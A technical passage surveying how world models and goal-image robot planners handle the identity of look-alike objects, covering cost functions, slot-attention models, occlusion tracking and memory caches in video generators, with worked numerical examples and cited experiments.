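V-JEPA 2 had an advantage in the closed-box tests because its encoder processed the whole clip together. V-JEPA 2-AC encodes each frame separately, so the features of a closed box contain no information from the frames in which the ball went in. Only the predictor could supply that information, but the planning formula starts each rollout from the current frame. DINO-WM's predictor receives a short history, which helps only if it reaches back to when the ball went into the box.

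Even when the encoder and the rollout both preserve a difference, the cost can give it too little weight. Suppose the image has 256 patches, of which the mark fills 2 and the robot's arm fills 20. If the error in each affected patch is the same size, an arm in the wrong position adds ten times as much to the cost as a mark on the wrong cup. The table compares three plans, with the error in a mark patch set to 1. Each cost is a sum over all patches, and using the average instead would not change the order of the plans.

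| Plan | Error per arm patch | Squared cost | Absolute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right cup, arm far from its goal position | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Right cup, arm slightly off | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Wrong cup, arm exactly in position | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Both costs rank the wrong cup above the right one if the arm is far off. If the arm is only slightly off, the squared cost ranks the right cup first, but the absolute cost still ranks the wrong one first. Squaring shrinks small errors, so many slightly wrong patches count for less. In this example, an absolute cost like V-JEPA 2-AC's would be more likely to rank the wrong cup first than a squared cost like DINO-WM's. Real features are more complicated, since a patch's features also depend on the rest of the image and a mark may affect more than the patches it covers.

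Giving the mark a small weight does no harm if the planner finds a plan that gets both the cup and the arm right, because that plan has zero cost. The small weight matters when the right cup is harder to reach or when prediction errors are as large as the mark's share of the cost. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that helps estimate the effect of prediction errors. If *N* plans are equally good in reality and their predicted costs have independent, bell-shaped errors with standard deviation *σ*, the lowest predicted cost is too low by about *σ*√(2 ln *N*). That is 4.27*σ* for 9,000 plans and 3.03*σ* for 100. If 9,000 plans move the wrong cup and only 100 move the right one, a plan that moves the wrong cup will usually have the lowest predicted cost unless the mark adds more than about 1.2*σ* to the cost of such plans. A real search departs from these assumptions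 because each round of candidates depends on the last.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos improved planning by changing only how the distance to the goal is measured, though their tasks had no look-alike objects. In one task, a ball has to go through a doorway to reach a goal on the other side of a wall. The raw feature distance can be low when the ball is near the goal but on the wrong side of the wall. They kept the encoder and predictor fixed and trained a small network to transform the features before comparing them. Success rose from 27 to 49 of 50 trials, and from 82% to 96% in a second maze.

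### What replanning repairs

Replanning corrects a prediction that has drifted from the real scene, for example when a pushed cup slides further than predicted. It also restores a cup to the prediction after the predictor lost it behind the arm, if the cup is visible again in the robot's next image. Until then, the planner may act on a prediction in which the cup is missing.

A new image doesn't make the goal more specific, though. The planner compares every new prediction with the same goal image, using the same encoder and cost function. If two identical cups match the goal image equally well, they still do after ten rounds of planning. The planner may even switch cups between rounds, so the gripper starts towards one and then turns to the other. Once either cup is on the tray and the rest of the scene matches, the cost is at its minimum, so the planner won't correct a wrong choice.

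### When a substitute will do

Many tasks don't depend on which of several similar objects the planner uses. Someone who asks for a clean cup on a tray will accept any clean cup, so a planner that picks the nearest one saves time. A planner required to use the cup in the goal image would do worse if that cup were at the back of a cupboard.

Patients' blood samples are not interchangeable, even when they look alike. Two tubes may have the same cap and the same volume of blood, but only one contains the right patient's blood. If the robot puts the other tube in the analyser, the final image may still match the goal image, and the result will go to the wrong person. An image shows whose blood is in a tube only if a label is visible, and even then the label may fill only two of 256 patches. A planner for this task needs a separate check of the label before it acts, because a low planning cost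 doesn't show that the tube is the right one.

Objects that look alike can also stop being interchangeable during a task. For example, if a robot puts a coin in one of two identical boxes, a goal image from before then doesn't show which box has the coin.

### Planning failures without look-alikes

Planners often fail at tasks where mistaken identity plays no part, so a low success rate is weak evidence that a model confuses objects. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested planners on 16 simulated manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. The tasks take an expert 16 to 53 steps. The table gives the success rates with V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of V-JEPA 2, when the planner relied on its own predictions after the first image and when it replanned after each step.

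| Rollout and target | First image only | Replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps, final goal image | 23% | 30% |
| Thirty steps, final goal image | 36% | 52% |
| Five steps, subgoals five steps ahead | not reported | 76% |

Replanning helped much more when the rollout was long enough to reach the goal. With a five-step rollout and a distant goal, the new image corrects the starting point, but good and bad plans still end at similar distances from the goal image. The thirty-step planner in the table used six times as much rollout computation as the five-step planner. When limited to the same amount, it succeeded in 47% of episodes, so most of its advantage came from the longer rollout.

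A control experiment rules out confusion between objects as the main explanation for this limit. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly, and scored plans by the true distances of the hand and the objects from their targets. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when the target was twenty steps away instead of five and the rollout stayed at five steps. The learned model reached 40% at the same twenty-step distance. The subgoals that raised success to 76% came from expert demonstrations, which a robot with a new task would not have.

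Jia and colleagues distinguish two other causes of planning failure by taking an action sequence known to work and calculating its cost with the planner's own model. In a *search failure*, this known solution has a lower cost than every plan the planner tried. In a *scoring failure*, the planner tried a plan whose cost is no higher than the known solution's, but that plan fails.

In PushT, a disc pushes a single T-shaped block, so the planner can't push the wrong one. Search failures accounted for 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with another model, JEPA-WM. Adding action sequences from demonstrations to the planner's candidates raised the number of tasks solved with DINO-WM from 62 to 78 of 96.

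On Jia and colleagues' Metaworld tasks, the known solution never had a lower cost than the planner's own candidates. The planner therefore failed because it scored plans wrongly, and more search would not have helped. The cost function was sound, but the model's faulty predictions made bad plans look good. On images of what really happened, the cost function gave a successful outcome a lower cost than a failed one about 94% of the time. On the model's predictions, it did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. In one case, the model predicted that an action would open a door, but the door stayed half open.

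Neither paper attributes its failures to mistaken identity, but their methods could help find such errors because they separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the cost function. They also add the search to the encoder, rollout and cost function as a possible source of error, since it may never try a plan for the right cup.

### Actions without a clear object

In an interactive world model, it can also be unclear which object an action should move. *WMEval* (Hu, Huang et al., 2026) tested six such models, including Google's Project Genie and LingBot-World, by giving each model and a physics simulator matching sequences of actions. The starting images often contained several similar objects close together. None of the models had an explicit way to select one object, so a command might move the camera or the whole scene instead of the intended object. The same command could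 have different effects in different runs.

Hu and colleagues list this as a recurring failure but don't count how often it happened. The problem is probably smaller for a robot planner because its actions describe the movement of a visible gripper, and the gripper's path determines which cup it touches. The predictor may still move the wrong cup if two stand side by side.

One of the benchmark's tests would also miss some identity errors. In this test, a vision-language model answers questions about a chain of events in which a ball rolls into a stack of beams and topples it. The questions concern cause and effect, so Hu and colleagues warn that a video with the right kind of motion but the wrong objects can score close to the simulator.

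### Distractors that resemble the target

The experiment that comes closest to testing look-alikes in goal-image planning adds moving distractors to the camera images. In *World Models with Configurable Perception*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took objects from other recordings of the same tasks, recoloured them and pasted up to eight into each scene. The tasks were moving an agent between two rooms, pushing a T-shaped block and moving a cube with a robot arm. In the cube task, the distractors were whole scenes with recoloured arms, arranged side by side.

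ConfigWM receives a written query that specifies the target, along with the goal image. Its encoder learned to turn a cluttered image and a query into the features of the same image without distractors. The planner then uses the usual squared distance between predicted and goal features. With eight distractors, ConfigWM kept 83.8% of the success rate it had with none, while the other systems kept 42.0% on average. Each system was trained and tested with the same number of distractors, so unfamiliar clutter alone does not explain the other systems' larger drop.

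When Shen and colleagues changed only the query, so that it named the wrong object, average success fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% achieved by random actions. ConfigWM's planning therefore depends on being told which object matters, and a goal image alone may not provide that information.

The distractors exist only in the images, so the robot can't push them or carry them to the goal, and the experiment doesn't measure how often a planner moves the wrong object. A planner may fail because moving shapes disturb the feature distance, even if it doesn't mistake a distractor for the target. The distractors also differ from the target in colour, so the query can specify the target in words.

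*Grounded World Model* (2026) describes a planner that is given its goal in words instead of as an image. In one test, it had to open the drawer of one of three cabinets that differed in colour and size. It chose the right drawer in five of six tasks, and in the sixth it opened the middle-sized cabinet instead of the smallest. The planner could choose the wrong object in this test, but the cabinets looked different, and a description of appearance could not distinguish identical ones.

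A brief search of work published up to October 2026 found no experiment in which a goal-image planner could pick up the wrong one of two objects that look alike, or in which two such objects swapped places before the planner acted.

### A test that counts the right cup

Such a test is easiest to build in a simulator, which records the identity of each cup throughout. Two white cups stand at equal distances from a tray and a mat, and one has a small mark. The goal image shows the marked cup on the tray and the other on the mat. Both cups have to move, so neither can be identified by staying in place. The distances are short enough for the rollout to reach the goal, since otherwise the limits that Alrasheed and colleagues found would dominate the results.

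As in the two-object probe, each scene has a mirrored partner, here with the cups in each other's places and the same goal image. A planner that ignores the mark will therefore score 50% among completed trials. Two further versions show how to interpret the result:

- **One red cup and one blue cup.** A planner that fails here has trouble with the task itself or with large differences in appearance.
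- **Two cups without a mark.** The simulator still labels one of them as intended, but the goal image fits both arrangements. A score clearly different from 50% would reveal an unintended clue.

An attempt should count as successful only if each cup ends up in its own place. Suppose a planner makes 200 attempts with the marked cup, of which 88 end with each cup in its proper place, 72 with the cups swapped and 40 with the task unfinished. If either cup were accepted in each place, the success rate would be 80%. But the right cup ends up on the tray in only 44% of all attempts and 55% of the 160 finished ones. With a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, 55% is not clearly better than guessing.

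Further measurements on the same scenes can show where the planner lost the mark:

| Part | Measurement | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Train a linear probe to tell images of the correct arrangement from images of the exchanged one | The probe does no better than chance on new scenes |
| Rollout | Predict the result of actions known to produce the correct arrangement | The predicted features are closer to the exchanged arrangement |
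| Cost | Compare both arrangements in real images while moving the arm away from its goal position | A small movement of the arm makes the exchanged arrangement cheaper |
| Search | Run the candidate plans in the simulator | No candidate produces the correct arrangement |

The cost measurement gives the distance, in centimetres, that the arm can be out of position before the exchanged arrangement has the lower cost. If that distance is 1 cm and the planner usually misses by 2 cm, the mark has little influence on which arrangement the planner chooses. Replacing the predictor with the simulator would also test whether the rollout causes the exchanges, since any that remain must have another cause.

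An encoder can pass the test even if the planner doesn't use the information the probe reads. Hara and Suzuki trained models so that a linear readout could recover the positions that determine success. This improved planning in several tasks, but with a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, the readout became more accurate while the success rate fell. Similarly, a probe could easily find a distinguishing mark that contributes almost nothing to the distance to the goal.

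## Models that give each object its own state

Slot models represent a scene as a short list of vectors, called slots, ideally one for each object. By contrast, when a planner compares a predicted scene with a goal image patch by patch, no part of the model's state stands for a particular cup. In a slot model, if slot 2 describes the cup with the ball under it at every step, the number 2 can serve as that cup's identity even if another cup looks exactly the same, but it is difficult to keep slot 2 on that cup.

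### How slots divide up a frame

Most of these models use slot attention, a method from 2020. Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026), in *Slot-MPC*, set out how it processes a frame:

1. An encoder computes a feature vector for each location in the frame.
2. The network scores how well each slot matches each location.
3. The slots compete for each location. A softmax function turns their scores there into shares that add up to 1, so one slot can gain only if others lose.
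4. Each slot's shares become its weights, which the network rescales so that they add up to 1 over all locations. The slot then takes the weighted average of the features.
5. A small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's old contents.

If two slots score 3 and 0 at some location, their shares are e³/(e³ + e⁰) = 0.95 and 0.05. The model can repeat steps 2 to 5 several times per frame. A decoder then rebuilds the frame or its features from the slots, and training reduces the reconstruction error, which requires no object labels.

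The order of the slots is arbitrary. The same network processes every slot, so swapping the starting contents of two slots also swaps their results. *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) points out that video models therefore need a way to anchor each object to a slot. Otherwise, slot 1 could describe a cup in one frame and a tray in the next.

One way to keep each slot on the same object is to start each frame from the previous frame's slots. A slot that described the left-hand cup already resembles that cup's features, so it will probably describe the same cup again. SAVi, a video model from 2022, works this way. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) does the same with slot encoders trained on single images.

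The other way is to train the slots to stay consistent over time. SlotContrast, a 2025 model, uses a loss that falls when each slot is more similar to its own previous state than to any other slot in the training batch.

Both methods depend on the slots having different contents. Two slots with the same contents would get the same shares, receive the same updates and remain identical. The slots of two identical cups must therefore differ in something other than appearance, usually position, so they are easiest to confuse when the cups come close together or one hides the other. Psychologists' object files don't need different contents to remain distinct.

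### How a slot changes objects

The rescaling in step 4 causes trouble when an object is hidden. Suppose a screen hides the ball that slot 2 describes. At each of four locations on the screen, slot 2 gets a share of 0.05 and slot 1, which describes the screen, gets 0.95. After rescaling, both slots have a weight of 0.25 at each location. Slot 2 therefore takes in exactly the same features as slot 1, even though its share was much smaller at every location. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) and *iSEE* both trace the loss of hidden objects to this step.

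*TSA* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with a kayaker who disappears behind a capsized kayak. The kayaker's slot has to take its features from something visible, so it gradually comes to describe the hull. When the kayaker reappears, another slot takes over, and the model records the same person as two objects.

Freezing the slot while its object is hidden is not enough, according to Nguyen and colleagues. The decoder uses every slot to rebuild every frame, so training still encourages the model to use the hidden object's slot for something visible. Their remedy gives each slot an activation *α* between 0 and 1:

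*s*(t) = *α* × *s*(new) + (1 − *α*) × *s*(t−1)

Here *s*(new) is the slot that step 5 would normally produce. When *α* is close to 0, the slot keeps its old contents and contributes less to the reconstruction. The model learns when to lower *α* without labels for which objects are visible.

Freezing a slot also freezes its position, though, which is wrong for a ball in a moving box. iSEE therefore divides each slot into 60 numbers for appearance and 4 for position. It detects an occlusion by comparing the attention a slot receives with the most that slot has received before. During the occlusion, it holds the appearance fixed while a component called the walker updates the position.

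The walker follows whatever is visible at the object's last position. If a cone covers a ball and slides away, the walker follows the cone, so the ball's recorded position moves with it. The V-JEPA 2 predictor and Cosmos both failed at carried objects in the closed-box tests, but those tests differ from iSEE's, and iSEE's design suits this case particularly well.

The iSEE experiments used LA-CATER, a set of computer-rendered videos in which cones cover a target object and sometimes carry it. With a fixed camera, the target returned to its own slot after 86% of occlusions, compared with 32% for SlotContrast. This measures identity persistence directly, but for only one target per scene. If two identical balls reappeared, the stored appearance would fit both equally well, and only the walker's position could tell them apart.

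### Loci-Looped and its predecessors

Earlier systems for hidden objects needed more supervision or hand-built components. ADEPT, from 2019, relied on supervised object segmentation and a hand-crafted system for physical reasoning. OPNet, from 2020, learned from videos labeled with the positions of hidden objects.

*Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (Traub, Becker and colleagues, 2023) trains a model called Loci-Looped without such labels. The model learns mainly by predicting the next frame, although it also receives a picture of the empty background. Each slot has one code for the object's shape and surface and another for its position, size and depth order.

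At every frame, Loci-Looped has two versions of each object's state. One comes from the encoder, which looks at the new frame, and the other is the model's own prediction from the previous step. A gate mixes them:

*G*(t) = *α* × *G*(observed) + (1 − *α*) × *G*(predicted)

The position code has a similar gate. When *α* is 0, the new frame has no effect on that slot, and the model bases its next prediction on its previous one. The model then predicts the hidden object's state without new frames, but can still use them to update the slots of visible objects.

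A small network sets the gates using both versions of the state and an estimate of how much of the object is hidden. Training penalizes open gates, so the model learns to rely on its predictions even when the object is in view. Predictions made up 99.2% of the mixture during occlusions and 91.1% when objects were visible.

Traub and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 synthetic videos from the ADEPT dataset, in which objects move at constant speed and never collide. They tested it on 35 videos with a large screen in the middle. One or two objects enter, cross behind the screen and leave on the other side. When there are two, they come from opposite directions. The objects are out of sight for about ten frames on average, a quarter of their time in the scene.

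The table shows how many slots were still tracking the object they started with, with an error below 10%, when it left the scene. Loci-v1 is the previous version of the model. Loci-Unlooped can't feed its predicted codes straight back. Loci-Visibility can, but a fixed rule replaces the learned gate and mixes in more of the prediction as more of the object is hidden.

| Model | Slots that ended on their object | Mean tracking error |
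|---|---|---|
| Loci-Looped | 96.6% | 2.6 |
| Loci-Visibility | 43.6% | 7.7 |
| Loci-v1 | 38.4% | 12.5 |
| Loci-Unlooped | 7.4% | 12.4 |
| G-SWM | 7.1% | 26.8 |
| SAVi | 3.2% | 26.7 |

SAVi's result shows that starting from the previous slots helps little when an object disappears completely. The 96.6% counts only slots that had found an object before the occlusion, so it leaves out objects that no slot found. Loci-Looped scored 0.84 (1 is perfect) on a broader tracking measure that also accounts for missed objects.

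The two-object videos test whether a model keeps track of which object is which, because a slot that switched objects would end up on the wrong side of the scene. This makes them stronger evidence than a test with a single ball. But the objects always cross and never bounce, so a model can succeed by continuing each one at its previous speed and direction. In a shell game, the model must also follow a container that changes direction.

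Traub and colleagues tested collisions separately, with three balls of different colours. After ten frames of video, Loci-Looped predicted the balls' positions more accurately than G-SWM when they collided (an error of 0.17 against 0.24). It was less accurate than G-SWM when the balls moved on separate planes and passed one another (0.20 against 0.07). Traub and colleagues note that Loci-Looped needs a way to represent several possible futures, which matters when objects are equally likely to cross or bounce.

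### Matching slots to a goal image

Slot-MPC uses slots for planning. It works as follows:

1. An encoder based on SAVi turns the current image and the goal image into four slots each, with 128 numbers per slot.
2. A predictor estimates how the current slots will change under a sequence of actions.
3. The Hungarian algorithm pairs each predicted slot with one goal slot. It chooses the pairing with the smallest total Euclidean distance.
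4. The cost is the sum of the squared differences within the pairs.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the actions to reduce the cost. The robot replans after each action.

The planner needs the slots paired because the same object may be in slot 1 of one image and slot 3 of the other. But the pairing depends only on the slots' contents, so it can wrongly match an object with a lookalike.

Suppose two identical cups stand on a line, with A at 0 and B at 10, and the user wants to swap them. If the planner's objective pairs each cup with its own goal position, each cup is 10 from its goal and the total distance is 20. If the objective allows any pairing, the algorithm pairs A with the goal cup at 0 and B with the goal cup at 10, so the total is 0 and the planner does nothing. Squaring the distances changes the first total to 200 but leaves the second at 0.

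Different colours don't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose A is now red and B blue, and this difference counts as much as 3 units of distance. The wrong pairing has a total distance of 6, which is still less than the right pairing's 20. The squared distances in the wrong pairing add up to 2 × 3² = 18, and a completed exchange would reduce that sum to 0.

However, the cost rises before it falls. If both cups move towards their goals at the same rate, the cost peaks at about 59 when each has covered 4.5 units, and the right pairing has the lower cost only after that point. Gradient descent follows changes that lower the cost immediately, so it would leave the cups where they are unless its initial plan already took them past the peak. A planner that samples many plans could find the full exchange.

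The planner could avoid this by pairing the slots once, with the user's help, and keeping the pairs fixed while it plans. The fixed pairs would serve the same purpose as the mark in the pixel planners, and would work as long as each slot stayed on its object.

Spieler and colleagues tested Slot-MPC on four simulated robot tasks, none of which requires similar-looking objects to swap places. The table gives success rates over 50 episodes per task.

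| Version | Button press | Lever pull | Stack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-MPC | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| Without separate object states | 62% | 48% | 20% | 4% |
| Without a learned initial plan | 32% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Sampling instead of gradient descent | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| DINO-WM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Slots made little difference in the first two tasks but roughly doubled the number of successful episodes in the stacking task, from 10 to 21. The comparison with DINO-WM is less informative about slots, because DINO-WM searches by sampling and has no learned initial plan. When Slot-MPC also searched by sampling, it did almost as badly as DINO-WM.

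Slot-MPC's advantage in speed is clearer. A planning step took less than half a second with Slot-MPC and about 5 seconds with its sampling version, compared with more than 140 seconds for DINO-WM. Slot-MPC's state has 512 numbers (4 × 128), while DINO-WM's has 75,264 (196 × 384).

### Whether better slots improve planning

In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) tested how much slot quality matters. They saved a SlotContrast encoder at several points in its training, trained a world model on each version and used the same planner throughout. They measured slot quality by how well the slots separated the objects over a whole video, so a slot that moved to another object would lower the score.

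In the block-pushing task PushT, planning success rose with slot quality and then levelled off. The correlation was 0.96 for one measure of quality and 0.94 for another. The model versions also differed in training time, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that cleaner slots caused the improvement.

In a second task, where a robot arm moves a cube, success levelled off much earlier. The quality scores are less useful there because they mostly reflect the large arm, not the small cube that matters for the task. Random actions also succeeded 48% of the time.

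Nazirjonov and colleagues compare the slots in a fixed order:

*J* = 1/*K* × Σ ‖*ẑ*(k) − *z*(goal; k)‖²

Here *K* is the number of slots. Predicted slot 1 is always compared with goal slot 1, so this cost seems to be the one that preserves identity in the two-cup example. The stated justification is that SlotContrast's slots are consistent over time. But a goal image may have no preceding video, in which case nothing shows which of two identical cups is A.

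In this setup, each slot starts from its own learned vector. If that vector makes slot 1 describe the left-hand cup in the current image, slot 1 will probably describe the left-hand cup in the goal image too. Slot 1 then describes A now and B in the goal, and the cost of doing nothing is again 0. This problem doesn't arise in Nazirjonov and colleagues' tasks because their objects all look different.

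Nazirjonov and colleagues also changed the scenes after training. When objects in PushT changed colour, the slot model kept the highest success rate and DINO-WM lost a moderate amount, while LeWM, which describes the whole scene with a single vector, mostly failed. In the cube task, the slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their normal success rates. Both models build on pretrained image features, which they consider the main reason for the models' robustness, so the slots themselves seem to add little to it. In PushT, all three models failed when an object's shape changed.

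Nazirjonov and colleagues tried a training method that masks some slots and makes the model predict them from the others. When the model had no information about the robot's own position, masking one slot reduced success in PushT from 84.7% to 72.0%, and masking two reduced it to 34.0%. These tasks did not require memory through an occlusion, so masking might still help in tasks that do.

### Seven numbers for each object

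*SCOUT* (Raj and Xiao, 2026) plans for a robot that has to reach or place objects on a crowded shelf, where items in front hide those behind. It reconstructs the shelf from up to five colour and depth images taken from the front. Each object becomes a slot with seven numbers: three for the position of its centre, three for its size and one for the probability that it exists. Besides the slots for visible objects, there are 16 for objects that may be hidden.

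A language model suggests which objects to move and in which direction. A search then tries these moves in a learned world model, which predicts how far each object will shift. The world model changes only the objects' positions and leaves their sizes and existence probabilities unchanged. With this design, an object can't vanish, split or turn into something else during a rollout, so the model doesn't have to learn object permanence.

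In simulation, SCOUT succeeded in 80.8% of trials when it observed the shelf only at the start. The best alternative used the same planner with a different world model and reached 72.8%. When the robot looked again after every move, the figures were 86.3% and 82.3%, a gap within the margin of error. On a real robot, SCOUT succeeded in 12 of 20 trials.

Errors in the reconstructed scene, such as a missing object, were the most common cause of failure in simulation and affected 7.6% of all trials. An object missing from the reconstruction has no slot, so it can't persist in the plan. In a separate test, the system found 72.6% of the hidden objects using several views.

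If two cans of equal size stand on the shelf and the robot has to fetch one, only the position differs between their seven numbers. The reconstruction also uses a learned description of each object's shape and appearance, but the seven numbers don't include it. For planning, SCOUT adds an object number, a category and a flag that marks the target. Both cans have the same category, so of these three additions, only the object number and the flag distinguish them.

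That is enough during a rollout, because each action specifies which object it moves. For example, "pull object 3 forward" changes object 3's position but not its number. Identifying the target is harder when the robot looks at the shelf again. The new images don't contain the numbers or the flag, so the system has to decide which of the newly reconstructed cans is the target.

Matching objects by position can select the wrong one. Suppose two cans stand 8 cm apart, the right-hand one is the target, and a robot accidentally pushes both 8 cm to the right. The other can now stands where the target was. If the world model predicted no movement, matching by nearest position would select that can instead of the target. A label on the can would identify the target, but only if the model's state could store the label's content.

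Raj and Xiao's failure categories don't include such mix-ups, so the results don't show how often they happen. Looking again raised the success rate, which suggests that correcting the positions helped more than any resulting mix-ups hurt.

### What separate object states cost

Slots help with identity mainly by letting a model store which object is which separately from what each object looks like. They can also make planning much faster. But the designer has to decide in advance what counts as an object and how many there can be.

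The number of slots is usually fixed. Vakhitov and colleagues set it to the largest number of objects expected in a scene, plus one for the background. If there are too few slots, two objects may have to share one, and the model then can't distinguish them. One object may also occupy several slots if there are too many.

Even with a suitable number of slots, an encoder may not give each object its own slot. In PushT, the VideoSAUR encoder split objects across slots and mixed them with the background. The better SlotContrast encoder put a robot arm and its shadow in the same slot. That does little harm when moving a cube, but it shows that slots group features that go together, even if they don't belong to a single physical object.

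Some methods adjust the number of slots to the scene, but this can make it harder to preserve each object's identity. SOLV merges slots that are very similar, so it could merge the slots of two identical cups. Nguyen and colleagues point out that these methods use only the current frame, where a hidden object looks the same as an absent one. They may therefore discard a hidden object's slot before the object reappears.

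Objects that divide or join are also difficult, because the model needs a rule for reassigning their slots. If someone cuts a loaf in half, the rule must either choose which half keeps the old slot or give both halves new ones. SCOUT needs no such rule because it assumes that objects are rigid and that none appear or leave. That is reasonable for cans on a shelf, but not for bread that a robot slices or cups that it stacks inside one another.

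Tests on real video are still limited. Loci-Looped, Slot-MPC and the planners in the study of slot quality were tested only in simulated scenes. Nguyen and colleagues used real videos, including OVIS, a collection of crowded scenes where objects often disappear and return. They report large gains in tracking measures that penalize identity switches on long videos with heavy occlusion. The iSEE experiments also included cars in real driving footage.

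In those tests, the models kept receiving new frames as they tracked objects, so a slot could resume tracking its object when it reappeared. During a planner's rollout, the model has no new frames to correct a slot that has switched to the wrong cup.

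## Video models with added memory of earlier frames

Many video generators produce video in short chunks and use only a window of recent frames as input. If a cup stays out of view for longer than the window, the model has to generate the table without any frame that shows the cup, so the cup may be missing or look different when the camera returns. A longer window delays this problem but increases the computation needed for each new frame. It can also lead to a different failure, in which the old frames are still stored but the model no longer retrieves them.

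Added memory is meant to prevent these failures, but how much it helps depends on what happened out of view. A building stands still, so an old view of it is still correct. If a ball kept rolling behind a screen, an old view shows the ball where it used to be, so the model also has to update its location. If two identical cups changed places, the model has to match each stored view to the correct cup.

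Most memory tests involve things that should stay the same, such as buildings. *Learning to Simulate Dynamic Environments with GameGAN* (2020) added memory to a game simulator to store static elements such as the background. *MIND* (2026), a benchmark, defines memory consistency as objects, layouts and textures staying unchanged when the camera returns, so under its definition a model would be penalised for correctly showing that a candle had burned down while out of view.

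### Stored frames that the model cannot retrieve

*Addressable Memory for Video World Models*, an NVIDIA paper by Wu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), explains how a model can lose access to frames it still stores. For each patch of a frame, the model computes a *key* vector, which determines when the patch is relevant, and a *value* vector, which holds the information the patch can pass on. It saves both in a key-value (KV) cache. To generate a new patch, the model computes a *query* and compares it with the stored keys. The better a key matches the query, the more its value influences the new patch.

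The comparison also has to take time into account. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) groups the numbers in each key and query into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the frame's position in the video. Since the keys and queries both rotate, the match depends on how many frames apart they are. One pair contributes:

*a* = Re(*A* × e^(*iθδ*))

*A* is the result of comparing the contents before rotation, *θ* is the rotation per frame in radians, *δ* is the number of frames between the key and the query, and Re means the real part. If *A* is a positive number, the expression equals *A* × cos(*θδ*).

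Suppose *θ* is 0.1 and training included gaps of at most five frames. The rotation never exceeded 0.5 radians, so a matching pair contributed at least 88% of *A*. At a gap of 30 frames, the rotation is 3 radians and the contribution is −0.99*A*, so a match lowers the score. Other pairs rotate at other speeds, so the total score need not reverse. But these angles never occurred in training, and the model may give little weight to a frame that shows the relevant cup.

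Merging old keys to save space causes another problem, because keys from different frames can partly cancel out. Suppose two frames that are 31 apart show the same cup and have identical keys before rotation. With *θ* at 0.1, the rotated arrows point in almost opposite directions, and their average has only 2% of the original length. For frames five apart, the average keeps 97%.

Wu and colleagues' method, WorldTrace, avoids both problems without retraining the model. It removes the rotation before storing or averaging a key, and applies a new one when the model reads the key. In the main experiments, the model can use six frames' worth of entries at a time, two recent and four older. WorldTrace always places the older entries two to five steps behind the current frame, whatever their real age, so the gaps stay within the trained range. However, these positions show only the order of the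 older frames, not how long ago they occurred. A model would need that timing to work out how far a hidden ball has rolled.

### Returning to a place after a detour

Wu and colleagues tested WorldTrace with a benchmark called LoopBench. The model generates a scene at place A, the camera travels to other places and comes back, and the frame generated on its return should match the first view of A. The score is the similarity of the two frames' DINOv2 features. The main tests used Matrix-Game 2, a generator with 1.3 billion parameters, and 51 videos for each route.

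The table compares four kinds of cache. The sliding window keeps only recent frames. The next two are partial versions of WorldTrace. One averages groups of old frames, and the other stores exact copies of frames in which a new scene came into view. The full version does both. A chunk is three frames in the model's compressed format.

| Route | Sliding window | Averages only | Copies only | Full WorldTrace |
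|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B–A, 8 chunks | 0.805 | 0.785 | 0.865 | 0.891 |
| A–B–A, 16 chunks | 0.577 | 0.591 | 0.723 | 0.798 |
| A–B–A, 32 chunks | 0.422 | 0.409 | 0.632 | 0.750 |
| A–B–C–D–A, 16 chunks | 0.599 | 0.588 | 0.721 | 0.805 |
| Full turn on the spot, 8 chunks | 0.406 | 0.378 | 0.400 | 0.423 |
| Mean over all 12 conditions | 0.587 | 0.576 | 0.715 | 0.778 |

The full version's mean is about a third higher than the sliding window's, and its advantage grows with the length of the detour. After 128 chunks, it scored 0.698 and the sliding window scored 0.251. On the full turn, however, it showed almost no improvement. Results were also less consistent on LingBot-World, a 14-billion-parameter model tested with only three trials per route. WorldTrace led on several routes, but on the 32-chunk A–B–A route it scored 0.274, below the sliding window's 0.319.

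These results show that keeping old views helps, but they are weaker evidence that large time gaps cause retrieval to fail. The sliding window deletes old frames, so it cannot retrieve them. A direct test would compare WorldTrace with a cache that keeps the same frames at their original positions. To show the effect of large gaps, Wu and colleagues rely mainly on calculated rotation angles, which they note do not measure attention quality.

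The "averages only" column shows that a trained position isn't enough, because averaging blurs the details that distinguish one place from another. In a separate measurement, 41% of the queries' attention went to 25 old frames when they were stored individually, but only 4% went to a single average of the same frames. *Memory Tax* (2026) also finds that added memory operations in world models can lose information and offset their benefit.

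LoopBench measures whether a place looks the same when the camera returns to it. Like VBench's subject consistency, it scores whole frames, and none of its routes requires an object to move while out of view. The method itself could also confuse look-alikes. In Wu and colleagues' example, a camera turns back towards a garage, and the query matches the keys of an earlier view of that garage. They add that this depends on preserving the features that distinguish the garage from other scenes. If two garages look the same, the query could match either one.

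### Retrieving frames by camera position

A model can use the camera's position to help tell apart two identical garages. *WorldMem* (Xiao, Lan and colleagues, 2025) stores past frames with the time of each frame and the camera's position and direction, then retrieves frames likely to show the same part of the scene as the new frame. The timestamps may help with objects that move. If one stored frame shows a cup on the left of a table and a later one shows it on the right, the model can use the later one. But if the cup moved while out of view, no stored frame shows its new location.

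WorldMem is designed mainly to keep a scene spatially consistent when the camera returns to it, but how well it does so is disputed. *Memory Forcing* (2025), which introduces a competing method, reports that WorldMem retains some memory of earlier views but generates inaccurate and unstable views when the camera returns.

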